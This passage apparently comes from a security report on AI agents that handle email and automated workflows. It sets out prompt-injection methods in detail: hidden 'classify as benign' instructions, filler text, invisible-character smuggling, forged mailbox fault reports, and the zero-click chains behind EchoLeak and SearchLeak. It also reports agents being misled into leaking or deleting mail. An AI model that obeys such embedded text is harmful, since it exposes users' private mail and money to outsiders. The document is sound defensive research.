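n8n's *End-user credentials* says that workflows use a *fixed credential* by default, which stays the same regardless of who runs the workflow. As of December 2026, n8n also offers an option that uses the account of the person who triggers the run. This option requires an Enterprise plan and is still in preview, and n8n warns against relying on it in production. It supports triggers including a manual start, a chat and a form for logged-in users, but not email or schedule triggers. An invoice mailbox built on n8n would therefore run on fixed credentials.

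Microsoft's Power Automate, which calls its workflows flows, also ties a connector to a person. When someone adds a step that needs another service, they sign in to that service, and the step then acts in their name, according to Microsoft's *Share by using co-ownership*. If an employee called Dave adds a step that writes to a SharePoint list, the list shows Dave as the author of each new item, no matter who triggered the flow. When an event triggers a flow, only the owner of the connection needs access to the data, and the people whose actions cause the event need no rights to the flow.

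The same training page warns of "inadvertent elevation of the permissions" among colleagues. Someone who co-owns Dave's flow can use it to reach SharePoint as Dave, including material they couldn't open themselves. The warning is about trusted colleagues who can edit the flow, but an outsider whose text reaches a model step may also influence what that step does in Dave's name, even without being able to edit anything.

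Power Automate can run a flow with the permissions of the person who starts it. According to Microsoft's *Share by using the run-only option*, a flow shared this way asks each user to sign in with their own accounts by default. The owner can instead supply a connection, which lets the flow do things the user can't, such as posting to a Teams channel they don't belong to. But the run-only option exists only for flows that people start by hand. A flow triggered by an incoming email can't use it because there is no user to sign in.

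A flow's actions may also fail after the person whose connection they use leaves the organisation, according to Microsoft's *Share a cloud flow*. Companies can avoid this with a service account, a login that belongs to a task instead of a person. Zapier, another large automation platform, similarly suggests that users create a separate mailbox for shared workflows. Sharing a connection to their own mailbox would let colleagues build workflows that read and send mail from it.

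A service account can have much narrower permissions than an employee's login, which limits the damage, but it doesn't restrict who can trigger a workflow that uses those permissions. According to *Zaps now require owner access to all app connections*, Zapier recently began checking that a workflow's owner has access to every connection it uses. This check happens when the owner turns the workflow on, so it doesn't restrict who can later send the email that starts a run.

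Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, shows why companies keep using stored credentials. By default, the person who builds an agent can let it use their own login. Microsoft warns that users could then obtain information or perform actions that only the builder's account permits. An administrator can forbid this, but agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail because nobody is present to sign in.

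Microsoft has been working on that restriction. A company notice reproduced by Itelio announced a public preview, from 30 July 2026, of triggers that let background agents run with the credentials of the employee they work for. This would stop an employee from using the builder's access through an agent. It would protect less against an outsider's email, because the agent reading it would still have all the permissions of the employee it works for, which the outsider lacks.

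*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes such a case. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only read permission. One message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the read-only restriction. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can verify which program is calling it, but cannot detect that a stranger's text prompted the call.

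### What the payment step receives

The hypothetical invoice workflow loses the same information, even with only one model and no agents. The mail server records each message's stated sender address and the server that delivered it, but the model's answer has no field for either. An action step copies the account number from that answer into the supplier record, replacing one that an employee may have confirmed by phone. The payment software later reads the new number with no sender information attached.

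The field looks the same whether the number came from a stranger's PDF or was confirmed by an employee. An investigator can probably trace the number later from the run history, but the payment software doesn't use that history. If the accounting system logs changes, the entry may well name the employee who set up the connector.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this *provenance loss*. The system keeps the content of a statement but loses the record of whether it came from outside data, a user's preference, a model's inference or an authorised policy. Later components can't recover the source from the wording alone.

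The software that runs a model's tool calls usually doesn't make up for the loss. Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which gives agents access to the payment company Stripe. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it.

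Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a mock payment system, using fixed output in place of a manipulated model. LangChain's normal procedure changed the payout account as that output specified. Developers can add their own check, so the finding applies only when they haven't.

Workflow steps that pass on information as ordinary prose can lose its provenance even without an attack. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that when models summarised a request or condensed it into a memory note, they often kept the claim that someone had authorised it but dropped the remark that the authorisation was unverified.

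Recording a judgement of the source in a separate field can help prevent models from treating weakly sourced claims as established. *LaunderBench* (2026) tested research systems in which one model reads the sources and cheaper models work from its output. When the hand-off was ordinary prose, the cheaper models treated weakly sourced claims as established in 76 to 96% of cases. When it included a fixed record with a correct judgement of the source, each model never made that mistake in 100 cases, and the models still accepted all 384 well-sourced claims. Each hand-off contained a single claim, so a long report may be harder to label.

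The cheaper models relied on the record even when it was wrong. In a further test, the researchers deliberately used a weak model to judge the sources, and the models that relied on its record accepted 159 of the 164 claims it had mislabelled and none of the 236 it had labelled correctly. If the invoice workflow had its model fill in a field called "source", the text of the invoice could influence that field as easily as it could influence the account number. To prevent this, ordinary software would have to fill in the field before the model reads the message, and the payment software would need a rule for what to do when the field contains "inbound email".

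## Can an email persuade an AI mail filter that it is harmless?

Traditional spam filters give a message points for terms common in unwanted mail, such as "rewards" or "expires", and hold it back if the score is too high. Later filters added statistical models trained on past mail. Some now also pass the message to a language model and ask whether it is phishing, which is mail that tries to trick the recipient into giving up a password, opening a malicious file or sending money.

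The model returns a verdict such as "benign" or "malicious", and ordinary software then delivers the message or quarantines it outside the recipient's inbox. A later check may release a quarantined message. This prompt-to-script path requires less precision from the attacker than the invoice workflow, where they needed a particular account number in a particular field. Here they only need the model to return "benign", and a format check won't catch this because both verdicts are permitted values.

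### What a verdict sets off

Verdicts also matter after an email is delivered. When an employee reports a suspicious email, someone has to examine it, and Microsoft estimates that in most organisations more than 90% of these reports are false alarms. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which its documentation now calls the Security Alert Triage Agent, takes over this work. It became generally available in November 2025 (Pinkston, 2025, *Microsoft Ignite 2025*). When a report creates an alert, the agent examines the email along with other evidence. It leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the email malicious, and labels the alert a false positive and closes it if it judges the report a false alarm.

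A false "benign" verdict is therefore an action, because the agent closes an employee's report of a real attack before an analyst has looked at it. Copies of the email may stay in colleagues' mailboxes. For email alerts, Microsoft recommends giving the agent permission only to read messages and security data and to manage alerts. With those permissions, a hijacked agent couldn't email anyone's correspondence to a stranger, but it could still close the alert, which may be all the attacker wants.

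The agent records an explanation for every verdict, and analysts can change the classification. But to find a wrongly closed report, they would have to review the closed reports, which is the work the agent is meant to save them. According to Pinkston, early results showed that the agent identified 6.5 times as many malicious alerts and improved the accuracy of verdicts by 77%, but there are no separate figures for emails written to mislead it.

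### Instructions, filler and split words

Many emails are written in HTML, the language of web pages, and the recipient sees only what the formatting displays. A sender can hide text by setting its size to zero, matching its colour to the background or pushing it off the edge of the screen. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes senders who combine several of these methods in case a security tool undoes one. A language model that receives the HTML source reads the hidden text too, often with no indication of which parts the recipient can see. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of phishing detectors for web pages, calls this difference between what the model reads and what a person sees "perceptual asymmetry".

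Some attackers hide instructions in an email that tell the model to classify the message as harmless. This is prompt injection in the strict sense, because the text tries to override the operator's instructions. The attacks in *Clouding the Mirror* made detectors classify phishing pages as harmless, and also caused refusals and malformed answers. A refusal may help the attacker just as much if the mail system delivers any message that has no verdict.

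Others hide harmless filler in the message, a technique known as text salting. If a filter measures the share of suspicious words, a 20-word message with six of them scores 30%, but adding 400 words of an innocent story lowers the score to 1.4%. Barracuda warns that filler can also change a language model's assessment of what a message is for and how risky it is, although the model doesn't calculate a share like this. The model is still following its operator's instructions, but the filler gives it misleading evidence.

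A sender can also split a telltale word with invisible characters. The recipient sees "funding", but a filter that searches for those seven letters in a row won't find them. Splitting can affect a language model too, because the model processes text as tokens. "Funding" may normally be one common token, but the split word may reach the model as "fun", a rare character and "ding".

Each technique needs a different defence. Software can delete invisible characters without analysing what the message means, but a detector that looks for suspicious instructions will miss a passage about a puppy, because the passage contains none.

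### What filter companies have found

On 6 September 2025 someone sent an email that supposedly contained an invoice from Booking.com. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* summarises an analysis of the email by StrongestLayer, an email-security company. The sender had included hidden text instructing any "LLM" (large language model) to classify the email as benign, on the grounds that it was a routine, low-risk notice from a business partner. The attached file exploited Follina, a Windows flaw patched in 2022, to run the attacker's code, and then downloaded a second file that also contained text aimed at language models.

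The hidden block also included irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse filters that detect a message's language. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, found attackers using hidden text for the same purpose. The Booking.com email combined this older trick with an injection. It is good evidence that attackers have tried to give filters instructions in real mail, but it doesn't show that any filter followed them.

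Filler seems to be much more common. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email-security company Sublime Security, described two examples in May 2026. One was a fake cloud-storage notice with the text of a real Adidas newsletter hidden at font size zero. They believe the attacker picked a newsletter that had already got past spam filters. The other posed as a health-insurance announcement and contained a passage from a romance novel in a colour almost identical to the background.

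Sublime's product caught both. In the first case it relied on signs such as brand impersonation, urgent language, suspicious links and a first-time sender, all of which remain despite the hidden newsletter. Bertiger and Wescott say that injections of the kind that make headlines, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, account for less than 1% of what they see.

A month later, their colleagues Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection Sublime sees in real mail consists of attempts to get a benign verdict. They were referring to the attacks in the May post. Sublime calls these "indirect prompt injection", but both examples in the post were filler. Much of what Sublime counts probably doesn't qualify as prompt injection under the stricter definition.

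The email that Scholten and Filar analysed was closer to a real attack. It offered a shared document, and the link passed through a Google address before reaching a page that stole passwords. A paragraph in small grey type appeared below the offer, after a long blank space. It imitated technical data about the user's browser tabs, then continued in the first person, as if an AI assistant were explaining how it used the data. It ended with the supposed assistant saying that it ignored any embedded instructions.

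Scholten and Filar think the attacker wanted the model to mistake this paragraph for its own reasoning. That would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a text's source largely by its style. But Scholten and Filar also suggest more mundane uses for the fake data, such as a tracking marker, so the attacker's intention remains uncertain. Sublime flagged this email too.

Wescott, a detection engineer at Sublime, told IT Brew of the filler technique, "We did not see it work", but said he could imagine a situation in which it would. He had seen a few dozen distinct cases in the week of the interview. He was presumably speaking mainly of attacks on Sublime's own product.

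Barracuda, which also sells email security, reported far larger numbers in July 2026. It had detected more than a million messages with hidden filler since April, all part of a campaign promising gift cards and expiring reward points. The filler consisted of random stories and project notes. Generative AI makes such text almost free to produce, so each message can contain different filler, and a filter can't catch them just by matching text from earlier messages.

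The company's next report, in October 2026, was mainly about a different target, assistants that summarise a user's inbox. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda found instructions for these assistants hidden in phishing emails. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. The sample used conventional methods to get past the filter. It came from a public-sector domain, its sender and recipient addresses were identical, and its attachment was password-protected so that security tools couldn't inspect it.

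StrongestLayer, Sublime and Barracuda all sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have a commercial reason to make the threat look serious and their products look effective. They also count only the messages they detect, so an email that fooled a filter completely would be left out unless someone noticed it later. Wescott's remark is therefore weak evidence that the technique fails, though the million messages are good evidence that attackers consider it worth trying.

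### Microsoft's search for hidden instructions

*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes how Microsoft's security researchers found the largest campaign in this area while looking for something else, namely emails with hidden instructions for AI systems. They searched for instructions written in Unicode "tag" characters. Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use, and its little-used block of tag characters includes an invisible copy of the ordinary alphabet, digits and punctuation. A sender can use these to write a whole sentence that most programs won't display but a model may be able to read. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling, and they had demonstrated it often in 2025.

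The first version of the search flagged every message that contained a tag character. It kept finding harmless emails with the flag of England, Scotland or Wales, because those three emojis use tag characters. After Microsoft excluded the flags, the remaining hits came mostly from email-security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique. These hits gave the team a baseline for spotting abuse.

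The search flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Volume peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February, and the high-volume phase lasted until mid-May. The messages almost stopped at weekends, which is typical of scheduled bulk mailing.

Microsoft built a detector for prompt injection, and it caught a phishing campaign that used invisible characters associated with prompt injection. The researchers examined a sample of the messages and found no hidden instructions. The messages offered business loans and credit lines, and the sender had broken up words such as "funding" by inserting a single invisible character. Spammers have long used invisible characters, but usually different ones.

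Finance-themed domains accounted for about 96% of the flagged volume. There were 148 on the first day, with names built from a small set of words such as "capital", "boost" and "guardian". Most of the mail went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service, and the links used its tracking addresses, which made the campaign look more like normal marketing. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that invisible characters don't change its moderation system's verdicts, though the service still sent many of these messages.

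Microsoft reports that parts of its filter that didn't depend on spotting the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages. These parts included statistical classifiers and checks on authentication, impersonation, and the reputation of senders, links and domains. The filter can also take a picture of a message and extract the visible text, in which the tag characters no longer split the word "funding".

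The figure comes from Microsoft's own records and covers only its own product. Microsoft didn't compare these emails with otherwise identical emails that lacked the invisible characters, so it is unclear how much the trick helped, if at all. Even if just under 1% had got past those other layers on the busiest day, that would have been more than 20,000 messages, although Microsoft might still have caught some of them by their tag characters.

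Microsoft advises companies to remove invisible characters before any filter or AI assistant reads a message. This takes little effort and counters both uses of the tag block, since it restores split words and deletes smuggled instructions. The characters are also a strong warning sign because they are so rare in ordinary mail, so the attackers may have made their messages easier to detect by using them. Removing them does not stop filler or instructions written in ordinary letters.

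### The operator's instructions to the filter

An attacker can sometimes fool an AI mail filter without hidden text. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested how well language models recognise ordinary phishing, written to deceive people. The test mainly varied the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. Litvak gave the same 2,000 emails, half phishing and half legitimate, to every combination of 11 models and 10 system prompts, for a total of 220,000 judgments. A model wrote the text of the phishing emails, but their links came from lists of real malicious addresses. For each email, the model under test had to decide whether to proceed with the link or block it.

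Five of the prompts described a general attitude, and a sixth gave only the bare task. These are the averages across all 11 models:

| Attitude in the system prompt | Phishing let through | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Trust in colleagues and routine | 37% | 32% |
| Helpful, not too restrictive | 40% | 36% |
| Bare task, no attitude | 43% | 23% |
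| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

The share of phishing that GPT-4o mini let through ranged from under 1% with the security-first prompt to 97% with the efficiency-first prompt. The efficiency-first prompt described an executive assistant whose busy boss dislikes delays, which a company could plausibly write. But the security-first prompt isn't usable either, because blocking 57% of legitimate mail would mean 570 wrongly blocked messages a day in a mailbox that receives 1,000.

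Litvak then tried a more specific rule, telling the model to check mainly whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. GPT-4o mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate mail. An attacker can exploit this rule by registering a domain for about $10 a year and using it for both the address and the link. GPT-4o mini caught 30.1% of the 73 phishing emails built this way. Across all models, the average catch rate was 43.1% for these emails and 84.6% for the other phishing emails.

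The models had mostly followed their instructions. Litvak examined 281 of the longer answers that let such an email through, and in 98% the reasoning was consistent with the rule about matching domains. In one answer, Grok identified the link's path as odd but let the email through because the domains matched. With the bare prompt, which didn't mention domains, the models caught 81.2% of the same emails.

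The test also overstated how well the rule would work in an office. The domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails, but real colleagues often send links to shared documents and video meetings hosted on other domains. GPT-4o mini blocked 72% of 100 additional legitimate emails with such links.

Another prompt let the models block a message with matching domains if something else looked wrong. With this prompt, GPT-4o mini caught 76.7% of the phishing with matching domains and blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail, but Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6% of legitimate mail. A company that changes its model therefore has to retest its prompt.

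Litvak argues that better prompt wording can't close the remaining gap because the model lacks the necessary facts. For example, GPT-4o mini called one attacker's domain "established", although it couldn't check the domain's age. The argument is more convincing than the test offered for it. Litvak chose ten emails because they had already got past three models, then ran them through the same models with the same prompt. Each model again let through seven to nine of them.

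The study left out sender authentication and past correspondence, which a real filter can use, and favoured fast, cheap models over the most capable ones of its time, so its percentages don't predict how a current product will perform. Narrow rules are likely to remain a problem, because an attacker who guesses a rule can satisfy it. Companies can create such rules without editing a system prompt. For example, Microsoft's triage agent learns from analysts' written feedback, and Microsoft warns in its documentation against lessons such as treating any email with a positive subject line as legitimate.

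### What the other layers catch

Filters that combine several kinds of evidence did well in the cases above, mainly because much of that evidence comes from outside the email's text. Adding hidden newsletter text to an email doesn't give a new domain a history or make a malicious link safe. Wescott therefore advises companies to treat a language model as one of several layers of detection.

However, attackers can exploit someone else's good reputation. The gift-card campaign Barracuda described used hacked legitimate websites and lookalike domains, and its messages passed DKIM, which checks that a domain has signed a message but not that the domain's owner is honest. Barracuda also recommends comparing a message's underlying source with the text its recipient sees, which can expose hidden filler regardless of the sender's reputation.

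Triage has less protection than delivery because an email that an employee reports has usually passed the outer layers already. More therefore depends on the agent's verdict. A company could let the model raise an alarm but not cancel one, so that a manipulated "benign" verdict would have no effect. But analysts would then have to go back to reviewing false alarms, which make up more than 90% of the reports and are the reason for buying the agent.

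Layered filtering also protects only against the threats the filter is built to detect. The forged cleaning bill sent to the invoice mailbox needs no link, malware or password request. It could come from a new but properly authenticated domain, and a filter might reasonably find nothing that resembles phishing. The hidden text in the PDF is meant for the model that reads the invoice after delivery, so the attacker doesn't need to include any text aimed at the filter.

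## Can an email make an assistant forward, send or leak mail?

After a filter delivers a message, an email assistant may read it. These assistants are agents that help users search, summarise and answer mail, and they often have wider permissions than filters. Some can only read the mailbox and write answers for the user, while others can send or delete messages without asking. An assistant's prompt can contain both a stranger's email and years of the user's private correspondence.

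### Forwarding rules

Intruders who steal a mailbox password often leave behind a forwarding rule, a setting that keeps sending copies of matching mail to another address. MITRE ATT&CK's *Email Collection* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists several groups that have done this. The North Korean group Kimsuky set such rules on individual victims' accounts. LAPSUS$, an extortion group, created a rule that sent all of an organisation's incoming and outgoing mail to a new account. Scattered Spider, another criminal group, redirected messages that would have warned users about suspicious activity on their accounts.

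The mail server applies a rule to every new message, so the copies keep going out after an administrator resets the stolen password. Intruders can also change a rule's properties through a low-level Microsoft interface so that Outlook and most administration tools no longer show it.

An assistant with permission to change mailbox settings could create such a rule for an outsider who never had the password. Suppose the hypothetical company's invoice agent reads a hostile email and forwards one supplier contract to a stranger. The leak is limited to that contract. If the agent instead creates a rule that copies every message containing the word "invoice", the stranger also gets next month's bills, learns when payments are due and can time a forged bill to match. After one successful attack, the mail server keeps running the rule without a model, so deleting the hostile email, installing a better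 model or disconnecting the agent doesn't stop the leak.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an assistant creating a forwarding rule because of injected text. The danger is inferred from how intruders use such rules and from what injected text has made agents do with other mailbox tools. Few assistants need to create rules, so a company loses little by withholding that permission. MITRE ATT&CK recommends auditing rules regularly, considering a ban on forwarding to outside addresses, and using a channel other than email to alert security staff to mass forwarding. These measures work whether a person or an agent created the rule.

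An email can also add an entry to an assistant's long-term memory, which, like a forwarding rule, stays in effect after the user deletes the email. Insinuator (2025), a security blog, described an email that got an assistant to save an instruction to recommend a security conference in every later reply, without making it sound like an advertisement.

Even a failed attack can leave hostile text in an assistant's notes. IronCore Labs, a security company, tried and failed to get the agent OpenClaw, running on ChatGPT 5.4, to forward private emails to an attacker. The agent recognised many of the emails as attacks and left the decision to the user when it was unsure. But it also copied or summarised parts of the hostile emails into the daily notes it keeps for following up on earlier conversations. The attacker's text could then return in a later session as the agent's own note.

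### A false account of the mailbox

Current models often resist direct attempts like those IronCore Labs made. An email that simply tells an agent to send private messages to a stranger contradicts the user's request and makes the attacker's goal obvious. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), since revised to cover newer models, Wu, Nan and colleagues looked for a way around this resistance. Much of the earlier research, including the LLMail-Inject contest, used simulated mail systems, but Wu and colleagues also attacked working applications connected to real mail services.

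Their method misleads the agent about the mailbox's technical state. The hostile email imitates a fault report from the mail system, for instance that the mailbox is full or that synchronisation has failed. It then cites a plausible maintenance policy and presents the harmful operation as the repair, such as deleting someone's mail to free up space or sending private messages to an outside address as an emergency backup. An agent asked only to summarise the latest email may conclude that it must fix the fault before it can finish.

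Wu and colleagues describe the agent's situation at step t as

C(t) = ⟨P, I, M(t), Ω⟩,

where P is the system prompt, I the user's instruction, M(t) the mail the agent has read so far and Ω its set of tools. From all this the model infers a state of the mailbox, E(t), and chooses an action that suits it. The attacker can change only M(t). But the agent has no separate reading of E(t) and works it out from the same text, so a false fault report in M(t) can be enough to falsify E(t). The user's instruction stays as it was, and the agent appears to be following it.

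Email is a good medium for forged fault reports because mail systems send real ones by email, such as the automatic reply to a message sent to a closed account. The agent receives both kinds in the same inbox.

In the controlled test, the researchers built mail agents with four common toolkits and six models, and gave the attacks four goals:

- stealing private mail
- sending phishing messages to the user's contacts
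- showing the user false text
- deleting mail or filling the drafts folder with junk

The researchers generated five attack texts for each goal and model and ran each text on all four toolkits, for a total of 480 trials. They tested other kinds of attack in the same way.

| How the researchers produced the attack text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Four standard templates that give the agent a competing instruction | 4.58–8.13% |
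| A model wrote it, knowing only the goal | 14.38% |
| A model wrote it in the style of a mail administrator | 22.50% |
| Three automatic methods refined it against other models | 5.00%, 26.04% and 33.13% |
| False mailbox state with a matching repair | 73.54% |

The false mailbox state was about ten times as effective as the standard templates, but those are a weak baseline. It also more than doubled the best result from an automatic method, which was 33.13%. The researchers had refined that method's texts against Vicuna, an open model from 2023, and an attacker who refined them against a current model might do better.

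The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three Chinese models, GLM-4.6, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The attack succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (57.5%) and most often against DeepSeek-V3.2 (85%). GPT-5.2 was close to the average at 72.5%. None of the six was safe enough to be given unsupervised access to a mailbox. These models came out in 2025 and early 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger ones, and it is unknown how the newest models would do.

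Removing the false fault report from the attack reduced the success rate to 23.13%, even though the email still presented the operation as maintenance. Removing the policy that links the fault to the repair reduced it to 40.42%. A fault report alone is sometimes enough, apparently because the model infers a repair without the policy.

Two reviewers also read the models' written reasoning in all 353 successful trials. In every one, the model treated the false state as real, concluded that this state was blocking the user's task and decided to deal with it first. This fits the explanation, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its choice, so the experiment with the missing parts is better evidence.

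In 27 of the 127 failed trials, the model doubted or ignored the fault report, and in 21 it processed the report but didn't accept the proposed repair. It refused outright in 16 and asked for confirmation or further authorisation in 12. Other failures had little to do with caution. In 16 trials the agent carried out only part of the operation, and in nine it called the wrong tool or gave it the wrong details. A more capable agent might make fewer of these mistakes, which would help the attacker unless the agent also became more suspicious.

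Ordinary mail filters may not catch these emails before they reach the agent. Wu and colleagues ran 120 of the attack texts through four popular open-source spam and phishing classifiers, which each flagged between 6 and 11. Commercial filters also check senders, links and domains, checks the researchers didn't test separately. But their attack emails did reach agents on ten public mail services, including Gmail and Outlook.

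### Sixty-three applications

For the second part of the study, Wu and colleagues searched GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and software, for applications in which a language model operates a mailbox. They found 104 candidates and kept the 63 they could get working with a test account. They filled the account with invented billing records and sent it hostile emails. They counted an attack as successful if it exposed one of these records to the attacker.

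All 63 applications eventually failed this test with each of the six models. On Gmail, the researchers needed 696 attempts to get a first success with every one of the 378 combinations of application and model. That is an average of 1.84 attempts, or a success rate of about 54% per attempt, compared with 77% for the same goal in the controlled test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 required 2.40 attempts on average and DeepSeek-V3.2 required 1.41, so the attacker needed about one more email against the more cautious model. The average was similar, at 1.89 attempts, when the researchers kept GPT-5.2 and varied the mail service.

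A failed attack email may leave a visible trace in the inbox, so an attacker who tries again risks being noticed. But an agent that handles mail automatically may process the second email before anyone has looked at the first. In this sample, 57 of the 63 applications can act without asking the user about each operation. The other six require confirmation for sensitive operations, and it is unclear how an attack that depended on sending mail succeeded in those.

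The sample included established projects. Fifty applications had both an official website or similar page and a public version history, and 41 had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Stars don't show how many companies use an application. The sample also leaves out the assistants that Microsoft and Google build into their mail products, which have defences that an open-source project may lack.

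The researchers reported their findings to 67 vendors, the makers of the 63 applications and the four toolkits. Twenty-two acknowledged the risk, including all four toolkit makers. This led to 16 CVE identifiers, which are entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws. None of these flaws had a fix when the revised paper appeared, so the researchers withheld the identifiers to avoid pointing attackers to vulnerable products.

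### Asking the mail server

Wu and colleagues then repeated the 480 trials with a series of defences in place.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 73.54% |
| Warnings in the prompt, or markers around the email | 71.25–72.92% |
| Prompt that forbids acting on unverified claims about the mailbox | 60.63% |
| Separate model that looks for injections or false mailbox claims | 69.58–71.04% |
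| AlignmentCheck, which compares the agent's reasoning and next action with the user's goal | 37.50% |
| Progent, which limits tool calls to those the user's task needs | 26.67% |
| Check of the real mailbox state and of the proposed operation | 0% |

The text-based defences did little to stop the attacks. Most attacks still succeeded when the model was explicitly ordered not to act on unverified fault reports, because it still had to decide which reports were verified. A detector has a similar difficulty, since flagging every message that mentions storage limits or failed deliveries would also block genuine notices.

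The researchers' own defence, EmailStateGuard, checks the state of the mailbox instead of trying to judge the email. Before an operation that depends on that state, it checks with the mail provider over an authenticated connection. If an email claims that the mailbox is full, the guard looks up how much storage is in use and blocks the operation if the figure contradicts the email. This works because the email's sender doesn't control the provider's answer, which is also why phoning a contractor to confirm a new bank account works.

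If a claim turns out to be true, the guard runs a second check on whether the user's task permits the proposed tool, recipient and scope, and whether the operation is a reasonable response to the fault. A full mailbox, for example, doesn't justify mailing its contents to an unknown address. This check is essential because an attacker could make the claim true by filling the mailbox with large attachments.

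None of the 480 attacks succeeded against the guard, which is strong evidence that it stops this attack but weaker evidence about attackers in general. The same team designed the attack and the defence, and it didn't test attack texts written to get past the guard. It also published no figures on how often the guard blocks legitimate work. A mail server can confirm only what it records. If a hostile email claims that an auditor needs last year's correspondence, the server has no record to check that claim against, so the guard stops the attack only if its second check rejects the recipient.

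### EchoLeak

All these attacks on mail agents need an agent with suitable tools, so a company might expect an assistant that can't send email to be safe from leaks. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot wasn't. Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software. It answers questions by searching the mail and files its user can open, and at the time it couldn't send email on its own. The researchers still got data out with one email, in an attack they called EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct it step by step:

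1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like an ordinary business request. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but this email addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves passages from mail and files that seem relevant and adds them to its prompt. One of them comes from the attacker's email.
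3. Following that passage, Copilot picks out sensitive information from the other material in the prompt. It writes a web address into its answer and includes the information in the address.
4. A filter removes outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual notation for a link but not a less common one, which the attack used.
5. The address belongs to an image. The program that displays the answer tries to load the image immediately, so the employee doesn't have to click anything.
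6. A browser policy allows images only from approved domains. One of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. It contacts the attacker's server, and the private information arrives as part of the requested address.

Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the researchers improved the odds of the second step by repeating the instructions under several headings that matched likely questions, such as how to arrange a leave of absence. They also told the "recipient" not to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so that Copilot wouldn't name it as a source. The employee might notice only a broken image.

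Displaying an answer is therefore an action step. Copilot only returned text, but ordinary software then sent an external request because of what the text contained. In the terms used earlier, this is a prompt-to-script path whose sink is the chat window, and like other such paths, it doesn't appear in a list of the assistant's tools. A designer also has to check which addresses the display will load without a click, and whether any approved domain forwards requests to other servers.

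Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. The catalogue entry (CVE-2025-32711) and Aim Labs' account followed on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is fair because it worked on a commercial product, but only the researchers who found it are known to have used it.

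Superhuman AI, an assistant in a commercial mail program, had a similar leak. When a user asked it to summarise recent mail, an injected email could make it pass on the content of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains that the display accepted images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, so a request for an "image" could fill in the attacker's form. Superhuman has since fixed this.

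In ShadowLeak, researchers used hidden text in an email to attack ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while it had access to a Gmail account. The agent could browse the web, so it could visit the attacker's web address with inbox data attached. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that such a request comes from the provider's servers. A company that monitors its employees' browsers and computers may therefore see no sign of it. The ShadowLeak researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the provider fixed it in early August. Again, there was no evidence of victims.

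### SearchLeak needed a click

A year after EchoLeak became public, the security company Varonis described another leak from Microsoft's assistant. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the victim had to click a link, but didn't have to type anything or click again.

The hostile text was in the link. Copilot's search page for companies accepts a query in its web address, and Copilot treated that query as both search terms and instructions. An attacker could therefore write a link that opened the genuine Microsoft page and contained instructions for Copilot to search the victim's mailbox, take the title of an email and put it into the address of an image. Because the link led to a Microsoft domain, tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to stop it. The attacker could send it by email, Teams or any other channel.

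Microsoft's safeguard against images in Copilot's answers turned the finished answer into plain text that a browser wouldn't interpret. But the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran. The request went first to Bing, which the browser policy allowed, and Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address. An email's subject line can be valuable by itself, since some services put login codes there.

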